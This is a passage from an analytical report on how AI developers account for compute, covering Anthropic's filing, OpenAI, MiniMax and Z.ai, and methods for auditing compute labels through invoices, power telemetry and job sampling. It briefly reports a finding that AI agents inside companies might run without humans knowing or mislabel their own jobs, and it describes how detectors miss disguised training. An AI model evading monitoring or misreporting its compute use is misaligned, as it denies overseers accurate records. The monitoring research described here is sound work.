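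Anthropic also cut its token prices, and it estimated that the cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises the ratio only to 1.78, so the price cuts explain little of the fall. A large increase in research could also have lowered the ratio, and a reader can't rule that out from the total alone.

### What the 85% margin measures

The Information reported a margin of 85%, far higher than 45%, in the headline of a column about Anthropic's S-1 filing (Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*). This is almost certainly Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives first-half revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the tokens served to customers, which leaves 85% of revenue.

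According to Kahn, cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.163 billion, so the gross margin was about 12%.

These figures also mean that Anthropic sorted its costs in two ways. Kahn gives another $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. That can't all be compute, because the whole company's compute and infrastructure expense was only $8.945 billion. It is more likely the entire research and development line, including pay. Revenue plus the $693 million operating loss gives total operating costs of about $17.0 billion, which leaves room for both sets of figures:

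| Sorted by function | First half of 2026 | Sorted by type | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $2.4 billion | Compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion | Everything else | $8.0 billion |
| Everything else | $4.9 billion | | |
| Total | $17.0 billion | Total | $17.0 billion |

Neither column shows how much of the $8.9 billion of compute belongs to each function. Cost of revenue can contain at most $2.4 billion of it, so at least $6.5 billion is on other lines. Research probably accounts for most of that, but those lines also include staff use of Claude, and free users' inference if Anthropic counts it as marketing.

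Gross margin also depends on how a company records sales through partners. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's share as sales and marketing. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and serving the customer costs $15:

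| Treatment of the cloud company's $20 | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | $100 | $15 | 85% |
| Left out of revenue | $80 | $15 | 81% |
| Cost of revenue | $100 | $35 | 65% |

Anthropic keeps $65 after these costs in all three cases. The choice also affects revenue per dollar of compute. If serving is the only compute, the ratio is 6.7 when the company counts the full $100 as revenue and 5.3 when it counts $80.

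### The dispute over disclosure

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, argue that investors can't judge from Anthropic's filing whether the company's computing capacity will earn a return. They want the SEC to request more information.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft finance Anthropic, sell it computing power and distribute its models. Anthropic did not disclose how much it pays each company or earns through each, and had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. Strauss and O'Reilly object to this, and believe existing SEC rules require Anthropic to file contracts on which its business substantially depends.

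Suppliers' filings fill part of this gap. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors analysis from before Anthropic's public filing, collected what other companies had disclosed about Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus recorded an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centers. SEC staff then asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement as a material contract. Other suppliers disclosed less. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a company that leases chips to Anthropic, but its SEC filing described the beneficiary only as "a customer". Even complete supplier records would show only how much capacity Anthropic bought, not what it used the chips for.

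The other complaint is that Anthropic did not report how many tokens it processed for customers, or its revenue and cost per token, although it bills for most of its usage-based sales by the token. It also didn't report how much of its contracted capacity suppliers had delivered or how much was in use. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with the oil and gas industry, where the SEC requires producers to report their output, average sale price and average production cost. They want similar rules for AI developers, with a common definition of a token so that investors can compare companies.

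Token figures would help separate serving from other compute. If a company reported that it had served a quadrillion tokens at a cost of $2.40 per million, readers could subtract the $2.4 billion serving cost from the compute line. The remainder would still combine training, experiments, internal use and idle capacity. Token figures would therefore be more useful to an investor who wants to know whether sales are profitable than to an overseer who wants to know how much compute goes into improving Claude.

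Press reports of the filing quote no reason from Anthropic for keeping compute on one line, but some of the business details in them support doing so. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign work to chips from four suppliers across several clouds. The suppliers' bills for those chips don't divide the cost between training and serving.

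An auditor can also trace a single line for compute to invoices and leases, whereas a split between research and serving would rely on the company's own job labels, token weights and rules for idle capacity. Managers could raise the reported gross margin by changing those rules, but they couldn't change the total that way. A company may also not want rivals to know how much it spends on research.

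These are good reasons to publish the total, but they don't justify leaving out a breakdown. Anthropic must already have decided how much compute to attribute to serving customers in order to calculate its cost of revenue. It could add a table dividing the compute line among the four functions, with a note on its rules for free users and idle chips. Readers could still check that the parts add up to the audited total. The table would reveal something about Anthropic's research spending, but rivals can already estimate that spending roughly.

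### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified the reporting in June 2026. Cape Fear Advisors gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. About half of all costs, or roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, including about 81% of cost of revenue.

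These figures don't separate research compute from serving compute. The payments to Microsoft don't show the split either, because Microsoft's data centers can run both. Some of that money may not have paid for compute, since Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models and owns part of the company.

Operating costs are a much better place to look for compute than the net loss, which can include large losses caused by a rise in the company's valuation. OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion, about $40 billion more than its operating loss. Such gaps arise mainly when a company's valuation rises and the shares it owes to investors become worth more. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, although the company pays no cash. Changes of this kind accounted for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026.

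MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese companies whose research spending Denain and Wu studied, report research compute separately from the cost of serving in their prospectuses, so readers don't have to work out one by subtracting the other.

Z.ai's figure for research compute omits hardware the company owns. Accountants record the cost of owned chips as depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years of use, and they often combine it with the depreciation of other equipment. Suppose a company pays $80 million a year to rent chips for research and owns other research chips that depreciate by $20 million a year. If it reports only the rent, it understates its research compute by a fifth. If it buys more research chips, the gap grows, and its reported research compute may fall.

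| Document | What it shows about compute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 filings | One total for compute and infrastructure | The division of that total by function, token volumes and capacity in use |
| OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as reported | Cost of revenue and the share of it paid to Microsoft | The division between research and serving |
| MiniMax's prospectus | Research compute, separate from serving | The division between final runs and experiments |
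| Z.ai's prospectus | Research compute, separate from serving | Hardware that Z.ai owns, and the division between final runs and experiments |

None of the four has a separate category for internal use. A company that moved 10% of its chips from experiments to research agents would probably report the same research compute as before, because both uses count as research and development.

### Renting, leasing and owning chips

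When the cost appears in a company's accounts also depends on how the company obtains its chips. If it rents computing as a cloud service, it records an expense as the capacity becomes available, even if the chips sit idle. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has to start paying for leased aircraft when they arrive, whether or not passengers fill the seats. Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, so an expense in one quarter can reflect a forecast of demand from the year before.

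If the company leases the chips themselves, it may account for the lease much like a purchase financed with a loan. It then records the chips as an asset, spreads their cost over the lease, and records interest as a separate expense. If it buys the chips, it pays at the start and records depreciation over their useful life.

Suppose a company needs a group of chips for five years. It can rent or lease them for $2.4 billion a year, or buy them for $10 billion. The lease payments are equivalent to borrowing $10 billion at about 6.4% interest. Leaving out electricity and buildings, the accounts would show:

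| | Cash paid | Operating expense per year | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting as a service | $2.4 billion a year | $2.4 billion | None |
| Leasing the equipment | $2.4 billion a year | $2.0 billion | $0.64 billion in the first year, falling to $0.14 billion in the fifth |
| Buying | $10 billion at the start | $2.0 billion | None, unless the company borrows |

The chips do the same work in all three cases. Interest appears below operating profit, so a company that switched from renting to leasing would report 17% less compute expense and a better operating margin while paying the same amount of cash. Its revenue per dollar of compute expense would rise by 20%.

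The expense for owned chips also depends on how long the company expects to use them. Spreading the $10 billion over six years instead of five would reduce the annual expense from $2.0 billion to about $1.7 billion. If better chips replaced the old ones after four years, the company would have to record the remaining $3.3 billion as an expense at once or over a shorter period. That year's research might appear to cost much more even if the company ran fewer experiments.

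Anthropic has begun to move from renting to leasing. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases equipment for data centers that other companies build and manage. Forlini puts the rent under the five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. That averages about $25 billion a year, as much as Anthropic's annualized compute expense for the first nine months of 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly give $161 billion for five-year equipment leases with Broadcom. If both figures describe the same leases, the difference of about $36 billion could be interest, which wouldn't appear in the compute line if Anthropic records it separately.

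The change will make Anthropic's figures from 2026 onward harder to compare. A lower compute expense per dollar of revenue could come from better models, less research or more leasing. Anthropic could help readers by publishing the chip-hours behind each year's expense or stating what the expense would have been under the old arrangement.

Capital spending, the money a company uses to buy long-lived equipment, is an even poorer guide to compute use when the company rents its hardware. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, or about 5% of its compute and infrastructure expense.

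Spending commitments include capacity that doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $895.4 billion of compute commitments from the amended filing. Reports on the original filing a week earlier gave totals between $475 billion and $750 billion, depending on which contracts the reporters included. Sacra notes that the $895.4 billion covers leases that haven't started, and that some payments run until 2045. Only $69.8 billion was due in the twelve months after September 30, though that is nearly three times the annual rate of Anthropic's compute expense up to that date.

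## Estimating the split from outside

None of the filings and prospectuses separates final training runs from the rest of research. Outsiders can estimate that division by subtraction:

exploration = research compute spending − cost of the final runs of released models

"Exploration" here means everything the company charges to research apart from those runs, including experiments, data generation and unreleased models. The method has four steps:

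1. Find what the company spent on research compute in a given period.
2. List the models it released over a slightly later period, since a model comes out some months after the work on it.
3. Estimate the cost of each model's final run, from either the chips and days it took or its FLOP.
4. Subtract the total for those runs from the spending.

Spending figures usually come from accounts or leaked documents. An outsider has to estimate the cost of the final training runs from technical reports and assumptions about price and utilization, so most of the uncertainty is in that estimate.

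### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024: $5 billion on research and about $2 billion on inference. Roughly $500 million of the research compute went to final training runs, which leaves $4.5 billion for exploration.

Press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing a cost spreads it over several years' accounts, so OpenAI may have spent more on research compute in 2024 than it recorded. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the $1 billion. It then added training and research together, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them. A different schedule would give different shares:

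| Assumed schedule | Training and research | Final runs as a share of that | Research share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $4 billion | 12.5% | 69% |
| Two years | $5 billion | 10% | 74% |
| Three years | $6 billion | 8% | 77% |

Doubling also assumes that none of the $1 billion came from earlier spending. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on such compute in 2023, half of that would have counted toward the 2024 charge, and the 2024 spending would have been $1.5 billion, not $2 billion.

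GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million for final runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train it than about its training FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The geometric means of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. The run would have cost $130 million if all three values were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all were at the high end. Adding about $110 million for the other models would put final runs at between 5% and 26% of research compute.

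For the other models, Epoch AI started from ranges of FLOP, some of them very wide. The range for the video model Sora Turbo ran from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, or about $1.6 million to $160 million at the prices and utilization used for this report's example run.

GPT-4.5 also shows why the release period has to be shifted. Its training probably ended in September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release it until February 2025. Epoch AI counted releases up to the end of March 2025. Stopping at the end of December 2024 would have left out GPT-4.5, the largest run, and cut the final-run share to about 2%.

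The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported losses, and found the total plausible. The check is weaker evidence for the split between research and inference, although $1.8 billion of inference spending would imply a believable margin of about 50%.

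### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their research compute in prospectuses. The dollar amounts below for final runs and exploration are calculated from the published shares.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Releases counted | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
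| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final-run share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |
| Exploration | about $4.5 billion | about $109 million | about $189 million |

Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could start from FLOP estimates and convert them to dollars. They handled the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a price, a utilization and any missing FLOP figure at random from plausible ranges, calculates the total cost, and repeats this 50,000 times. The middle result is the estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is.

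In each draw, the program applies the same price and utilization to all of a company's models, on the reasoning that both depend mainly on the market and the period. This widens the final range, because a wrong price makes every model too expensive or too cheap. If each model had its own random price, many of the errors would cancel out.

The assumed rental price affects the estimated cost of the final runs but not research spending, which is what the company actually paid. The estimate would therefore overstate the share that a company with an unusually good contract spends on final runs. If MiniMax paid $1.50 an hour and an analyst assumed $3, the estimated share would be twice the true one.

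### One video model in MiniMax's figure

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose compute Denain and Wu had too little information to estimate precisely. They estimated that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They found a large figure reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models.

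Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, or about $17 million. If that $17 million is right and only Hailuo 02 varies across its interval, the company's share ranges from 16% to 48%. Denain and Wu describe Hailuo 02 as about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute, but $18 million would be 56% of the $32 million implied by the 22.6% share. The mismatch may arise because middle values from a simulation don't have to add up.

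The 12.2% estimate is too low for MiniMax's models other than Hailuo, because the numerator leaves out Hailuo's final runs while the denominator includes its experiments. If Hailuo's share of research compute equaled its share of revenue, the other models would have used $95 million of research compute, and their final runs would account for 18% of that.

### Two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning

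Denain and Wu's article gives inconsistent utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, which could affect all their new estimates. The range is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints are about 10% and 3%, so the appendix's range makes the same reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

If reinforcement learning makes up a tenth of a final run's FLOP and the rest runs at 23% utilization, the midpoint for pretraining, reinforcement learning would account for 20% of the run's cost under the main text's range and 45% under the appendix's. The whole run would cost 44% more under the appendix's range. The appendix describes the simulation in more detail, so its range is probably the one behind the published shares. If so, correcting it to the main text's range would lower those shares.

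The difference matters little for a model with a short reinforcement learning stage. It will matter more for newer models, since developers have been moving compute into that stage.

### Why Z.ai has two research totals

In a separate comparison of company spending in 2025, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million instead of $216 million, probably because the two figures cover different periods. The $183 million covers the first half of 2025, while the $216 million also includes the second half of 2024.

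That explanation leaves only $33 million for the second half of 2024, so Z.ai's spending would have risen more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. This is possible for a young company, but MiniMax's figures are a reason to doubt the explanation. The comparison puts MiniMax's spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, whereas Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for a full year that includes those nine months. The longer period can't have the smaller total if both count the same costs, so the two analyses must also differ in something else, such as the cost items they include, the exchange rate or the dates they assign to a figure.

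For MiniMax, the contradiction is small only if it spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. For Z.ai, a correction could be large. If it spent half as much in the second half of 2024 as in the first half of 2025, its research compute for 2024 would be about $275 million, and the final-run share would fall from 12.3% to 9.7%, almost the same as OpenAI's.

The share could be even lower, because Z.ai's figure for research compute excludes hardware the company owns. If Z.ai did any exploration on its own chips, the true total is higher.

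### What the subtraction can't separate

The remainder includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If OpenAI had spent as much on data generation as on its final runs, roughly the ratio for Olmo 3's energy use, data generation would have made up $500 million of the $4.5 billion. Including it in the cost of a model would then double the final-run figure, but the spending reports don't provide the information needed to decide whether to do so.

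Any error in the estimate of final runs also carries over to the remainder, but it changes the exploration figure proportionally less than the final-run figure. If OpenAI's final runs had cost $1 billion, their share of research compute would double to 20%, but exploration would fall only from $4.5 billion to $4 billion. The method is therefore much better at showing that exploration is large than at measuring the final-run share. For that share to reach half, final runs would have to have cost five times Epoch AI's estimate.

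All these shares are percentages of spending. If final runs achieve 35% utilization and everything else achieves 15%, the final runs' share rises from 22.6% of spending to 41% of FLOP at MiniMax, and from 12.3% to 25% at Z.ai. Exploration would still be the larger part at both companies, though not by much at MiniMax.

Rapid growth causes a less obvious error. Experiments come before the final run they inform, so a company is often finishing one model while experimenting for a larger one. Suppose a company spends $4 on experiments for every $1 on a model's final run, and the cost of a model doubles every half-year. If the current final run costs $20 million, the next will cost $40 million, and the experiments for it, which are happening now, cost $160 million. The final-run share for the period is therefore 11%, although it is 20% for each model.

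According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Anthropic's compute spending roughly quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. Shifting the release dates by a quarter corrects for the delay between training and release, but not for the longer delay between an experiment and the release of the model that benefits from it.

### Spending at three companies in 2025

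Epoch AI's 2025 comparison covers research compute as a whole, so it doesn't require the cost of any final run. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last row gives research compute as a share of the two compute lines combined.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Z.ai, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
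| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Research share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |

Z.ai's 95% research share mostly reflects how little inference it ran for customers. It earned $27 million in those six months, and a company with few customers will have a high research share even if its research program is modest.

The figures for Anthropic rest on two assumptions. The Information reported that the company spent $4.1 billion training its models, and Epoch AI took this to be all of its research compute. If the reported figure covered only training runs, it would leave out experiments that run models without training them. Epoch AI also treated the whole cost of revenue, which it calculated from a reported gross margin of 40%, as inference compute. Some of that cost may have been for other things, such as customer support.

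A draft of Anthropic's prospectus later put the company's 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, according to Ifeng (2026), which summarised The Wall Street Journal's reporting. That is $500 million more than Epoch AI's research and serving lines combined. If all of the difference was research, the research share was 63%, and if all of it was serving, the share was 56%. Epoch AI's 60% therefore holds up fairly well, unless the boundary between research and serving was in the wrong place.

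Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI requires another adjustment because they account differently for inference sold through cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, whereas before 2026 OpenAI left that cost to Microsoft. Excluding this inference, which was roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, would put Anthropic on the same basis as OpenAI and raise its research share from 60% to 67%. Alternatively, one can add the compute Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to OpenAI's total. At Epoch AI's high estimate, a quarter of OpenAI's own compute, this would lower OpenAI's 2024 research share from 74% to 59%.

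Spending is also a rough guide to how much compute each company had. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data center capacity at the end of the year at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The memo is weak evidence because OpenAI had reasons to overstate or understate a rival's capacity. But the difference between the two ratios could be real, because Anthropic uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

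### Estimates since Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's filing gave outsiders better totals for 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and that less than a third was estimated to have gone to serving customers.

That agrees with the company's cost of revenue. If all $2.4 billion of it was compute, serving took 27% of the compute bill, not counting any free use that Anthropic booked as marketing. That is an upper limit, because cost of revenue may also include costs other than compute. If it doesn't, the remaining $6.5 billion, or 73%, overstates the research share, because it includes office work and other internal use.

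For the first half of 2025, the same calculation gives cost of revenue of about $1.0 billion, equal to 44% of the $2.3 billion of compute. The share of compute outside cost of revenue therefore rose from at least 56% to at least 73% in a year, even as revenue grew 14-fold. Research is the most likely reason, though more staff use of Claude or more free use booked as marketing would have the same effect.

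OpenAI's split appears to have moved in the other direction, toward inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that research and inference each took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, whereas research took about three-quarters in 2024. The company spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, so research compute still grew, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, while inference compute grew more than fourfold.

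Completing the subtraction for Anthropic would require the cost of its final runs. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' size or training data, so an outsider would have to estimate that cost from evidence about clusters and dates, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5. Applying the shares from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai to the $6.5 billion gives a range of $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion, but this assumes Anthropic resembles one of them.

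### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu also used their estimates to look at catch-up growth. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas, most of which fail. A company behind it can learn which ones worked from publications, rumours, a rival's outputs or just the fact that something is possible, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs.

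MiniMax's 22.6% share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% hardly does. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is reasonable because MiniMax's 90% interval without Hailuo runs from 6.4% to 23.5% and includes the published shares of all three companies.

The companies also differ in ways unrelated to their distance from the frontier. MiniMax makes video models as well as language models. OpenAI's figures mostly cover a period before reasoning models became common, and developers now have more post-training stages to experiment on. A comparison of one leader and two followers cannot show which difference caused the gap.

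Data from more companies would help, but the final run's share of compute may be the wrong measure of how much followers save by learning from the frontier. A follower can copy an efficient design or training recipe, which can reduce the compute needed for the final run as well as for experiments. If knowledge from rivals halved both, the share would stay the same even though the follower used half as much compute.

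The dollar amounts fit the catch-up argument better than the shares do. OpenAI spent about 41 times as much on exploration as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai. But it also built more capable models and had far more money, so those ratios don't measure what the followers saved by learning from others. A fairer test would compare what each company spent on experiments before reaching the same level of capability. That would require spending figures for each model, which none of the three companies has published.

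## Checking accounts that the organization keeps about itself

An outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't show whether a company's published split is right. To find out, someone has to check the company's own ledger, where staff or AI agents labeled compute by purpose.

### What an organization gains from a wrong label

Most wrong labels are ordinary bookkeeping errors, but some help the organization, so it has less reason to look for them. The table below uses the hypothetical company with 100 million chip-hours, $200 million of revenue, a self-improvement share of 57% and a gross margin of 70%. Each row moves 5 million chip-hours to the wrong category.

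| Error | Self-improvement share | Gross margin | Who might welcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving labelled as research experiments | 62% | 75% | Managers preparing to sell shares |
| A released model's rollouts labelled as research experiments | 57% | 70% | A developer close to a legal threshold |
| Data generation labelled as serving | 52% | 65% | A company that wants a modest self-improvement share |

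The second error changes neither percentage, but it lowers the model's training total, because the European Commission leaves most experiments out of that total. The other two errors conflict, so a company can't use one ledger to report both a higher margin and a lower self-improvement share. Auditors can therefore compare the serving hours in the ledger with the serving cost in the financial statements, after allowing for differences such as the treatment of free users.

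A self-reported figure can be accurate and still mislead. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the same report and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public learned how close the figure was to two only because an outsider had read both versions.

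If AI agents run most of the research, they may also launch the jobs and write the labels. An agent may mislabel a job by accident, for example by copying the label from an earlier job. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without humans knowing. Auditors therefore need evidence from sources other than the agents being measured.

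### Invoices, contracts and cloud providers' records

Supplier invoices and capacity contracts are the easiest independent evidence to get. An auditor can ask each supplier directly how much capacity it delivered, much as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a client's balance. The answers show whether the ledger covers all the rented chips, but not what the company did with them.

Confirming the total also limits how wrong the split can be. Suppose the hypothetical company's suppliers report 110 million chip-hours, not 100 million. If all 10 million missing hours went to research, the self-improvement share is 67/110, or 61%. If none did, the share is 57/110, or 52%.

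Cloud providers also hold usage records, which show how many chips a customer used at once and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposed that providers use such records to classify customers' workloads. Heim and colleagues thought the data providers already collect for billing would support a coarse classification. For more precision, a provider could define the technical characteristics of relevant workloads or train a classifier on measurements from the servers. It could also ask customers to declare their workloads and use the declarations as a reference point. Heim and colleagues warned that existing research on workload classification might not apply to frontier AI in ordinary commercial use.

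A provider's records are a good check on a job's size and duration. A job that holds 20,000 chips for two months is unlikely to be a small evaluation, whatever its label. However, the records don't show where the output went, and each provider sees only part of the work of a company that rents from several. Providers may also have a financial interest in the company whose accounts they help check, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all finance Anthropic and sell its models.

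### Measuring power and network traffic

An electricity meter gives a rough check on the ledger's total chip-hours. At Olmo 3's rate of 1.36 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, the company's 90 million chip-hours in use would need about 122 gigawatt-hours, plus a smaller amount for idle chips. A reading of 200 gigawatt-hours would suggest that the ledger omits some chips, but a reading of 140 would be weak evidence of an omission because energy per chip-hour varies greatly with the kind of work.

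More detailed measurements can help tell training from inference. The backward pass and weight update in training affect how a chip draws power. When many chips train one model together, they also exchange data in different patterns than they do in ordinary serving. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rejected numerical precision as a reliable way to tell the two apart, because developers train some large models at the low precision usually associated with inference. They considered it more promising to monitor whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, and expected this to be feasible within three years.

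Three papers from 2026 tested classifying workloads by measurement. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They took these readings once a second on machines with up to eight GPUs, during training, inference and other work such as rendering and scientific computing. They then trained a classifier to recognize training from the readings, without access to the model's weights or data.

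The operator's own software normally reports those readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to rely on them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. It probably depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, which makes the current quieter than in the rest of a training step.

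Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe for a different kind of test. The operator declares which work the chip will do, and the verifier records the current while the chip does it. Later the monitor flags any current that doesn't resemble those recordings, so it needs no examples of training. Kimpson declared idling and inference, then tested whether the monitor flagged training.

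| Test | Data | Training recognized | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, about 117 GPU-hours | 98.9% (overall accuracy 98.2%) | 3.1% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings on one GPU | Overall accuracy 97% for training, inference and non-AI work, on models the classifier had not seen | Included in the accuracy figure |
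| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one GPU | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | 0.6% while generating tokens, 0.1% while idle |

These are strong results under test conditions, but none of the three papers tested a company's production cluster. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari, and separately Gargiulo and Kulp, also tested disguised training, and their classifiers were less reliable at detecting some disguises they had not learned from. Kimpson's method depends on complete and correct recordings of the declared work. When the recordings left out idling, the monitor's alarm was on for almost all of the idle time. Other faults in the recordings can make the monitor miss training, so the verifier has to control how the recordings are made.

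Even a small false-alarm rate matters when real training is rare. If 1% of the readings from a serving cluster came from training, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about 4% of all readings as training, and three-quarters of those flags would be wrong. Kimpson's system, run as a continuous monitor, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring all 139,000 of the hypothetical company's chips would produce about 380,000 false alarms a day. A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain, however. These methods are therefore more practical for checking a sample of chips or estimating a cluster's total than for judging individual jobs.

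An auditor who wants a total can correct for the known error rates:

true training share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the classifier flags 31.8% of readings, the formula gives a true share of 30%.

### Why measurements do not show purpose

A chip does the same kind of work whether it is generating a rollout, producing synthetic data, running an internal research agent or serving a customer. An abandoned training run can draw the same power as one that produces a released model.

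In the hypothetical ledger, a perfect meter would record 34 million chip-hours of training and 56 million of inference. Of the inference, 23 million chip-hours went into improving the company's models. An outsider with only the meter readings could tell that the self-improvement share was between 34% and 90%. Even the lower limit holds only if none of the training was fine-tuning sold to customers.

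Measurements of a whole building's power use can also lead to wrong conclusions about whether its computers are training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three methods of detecting training, using modelled power traces. All three classified five kinds of non-training load as training in at least 97% of traces. One of the five was inference with demand that rose and fell at regular intervals.

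Measurement is most useful for checking claims about operations. If a company says that a cluster only serves customers, but measurements repeatedly show signs of weight updates there, the company needs to explain them. Even if the measurements show only inference, the auditor still has to find out who received the output.

### Tracing a sample of jobs

To check what a job was for, an auditor has to trace it from its label to its output. For a job labelled as serving, the auditor finds the account that sent the requests, checks that it belongs to an outside user, and checks whether any training dataset contains the answers. For a job labelled as research, the auditor finds the experiment, model or dataset that used the result.

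Suppose an auditor picks 200 jobs at random from those labelled as serving and finds 14 whose output went into training data and was not sent to any outside user. The estimated misclassification rate is 14/200, or 7%. Customer answers that the company later reused for training would not count as errors, because they stay in serving under the rule for customer traffic.

The standard error of this estimate is √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3.5% to 10.5%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small percentages, gives 4.2% to 11.4%. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many jobs. The true uncertainty is larger if the errors aren't independent, for example if one faulty script launched all 14 jobs.

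The 7% is a share of jobs, not of compute, and a few jobs can use most of the hours. Suppose the 200 jobs used 50,000 chip-hours in total. The effect on the company's 30 million serving hours depends on the size of the 14 misclassified jobs:

| Chip-hours used by the 14 jobs | Share of sampled hours | Serving hours to move | Corrected self-improvement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 0.3 million | 57.3% |
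| 3,500 | 7% | 2.1 million | 59.1% |
| 12,000 | 24% | 7.2 million | 64.2% |

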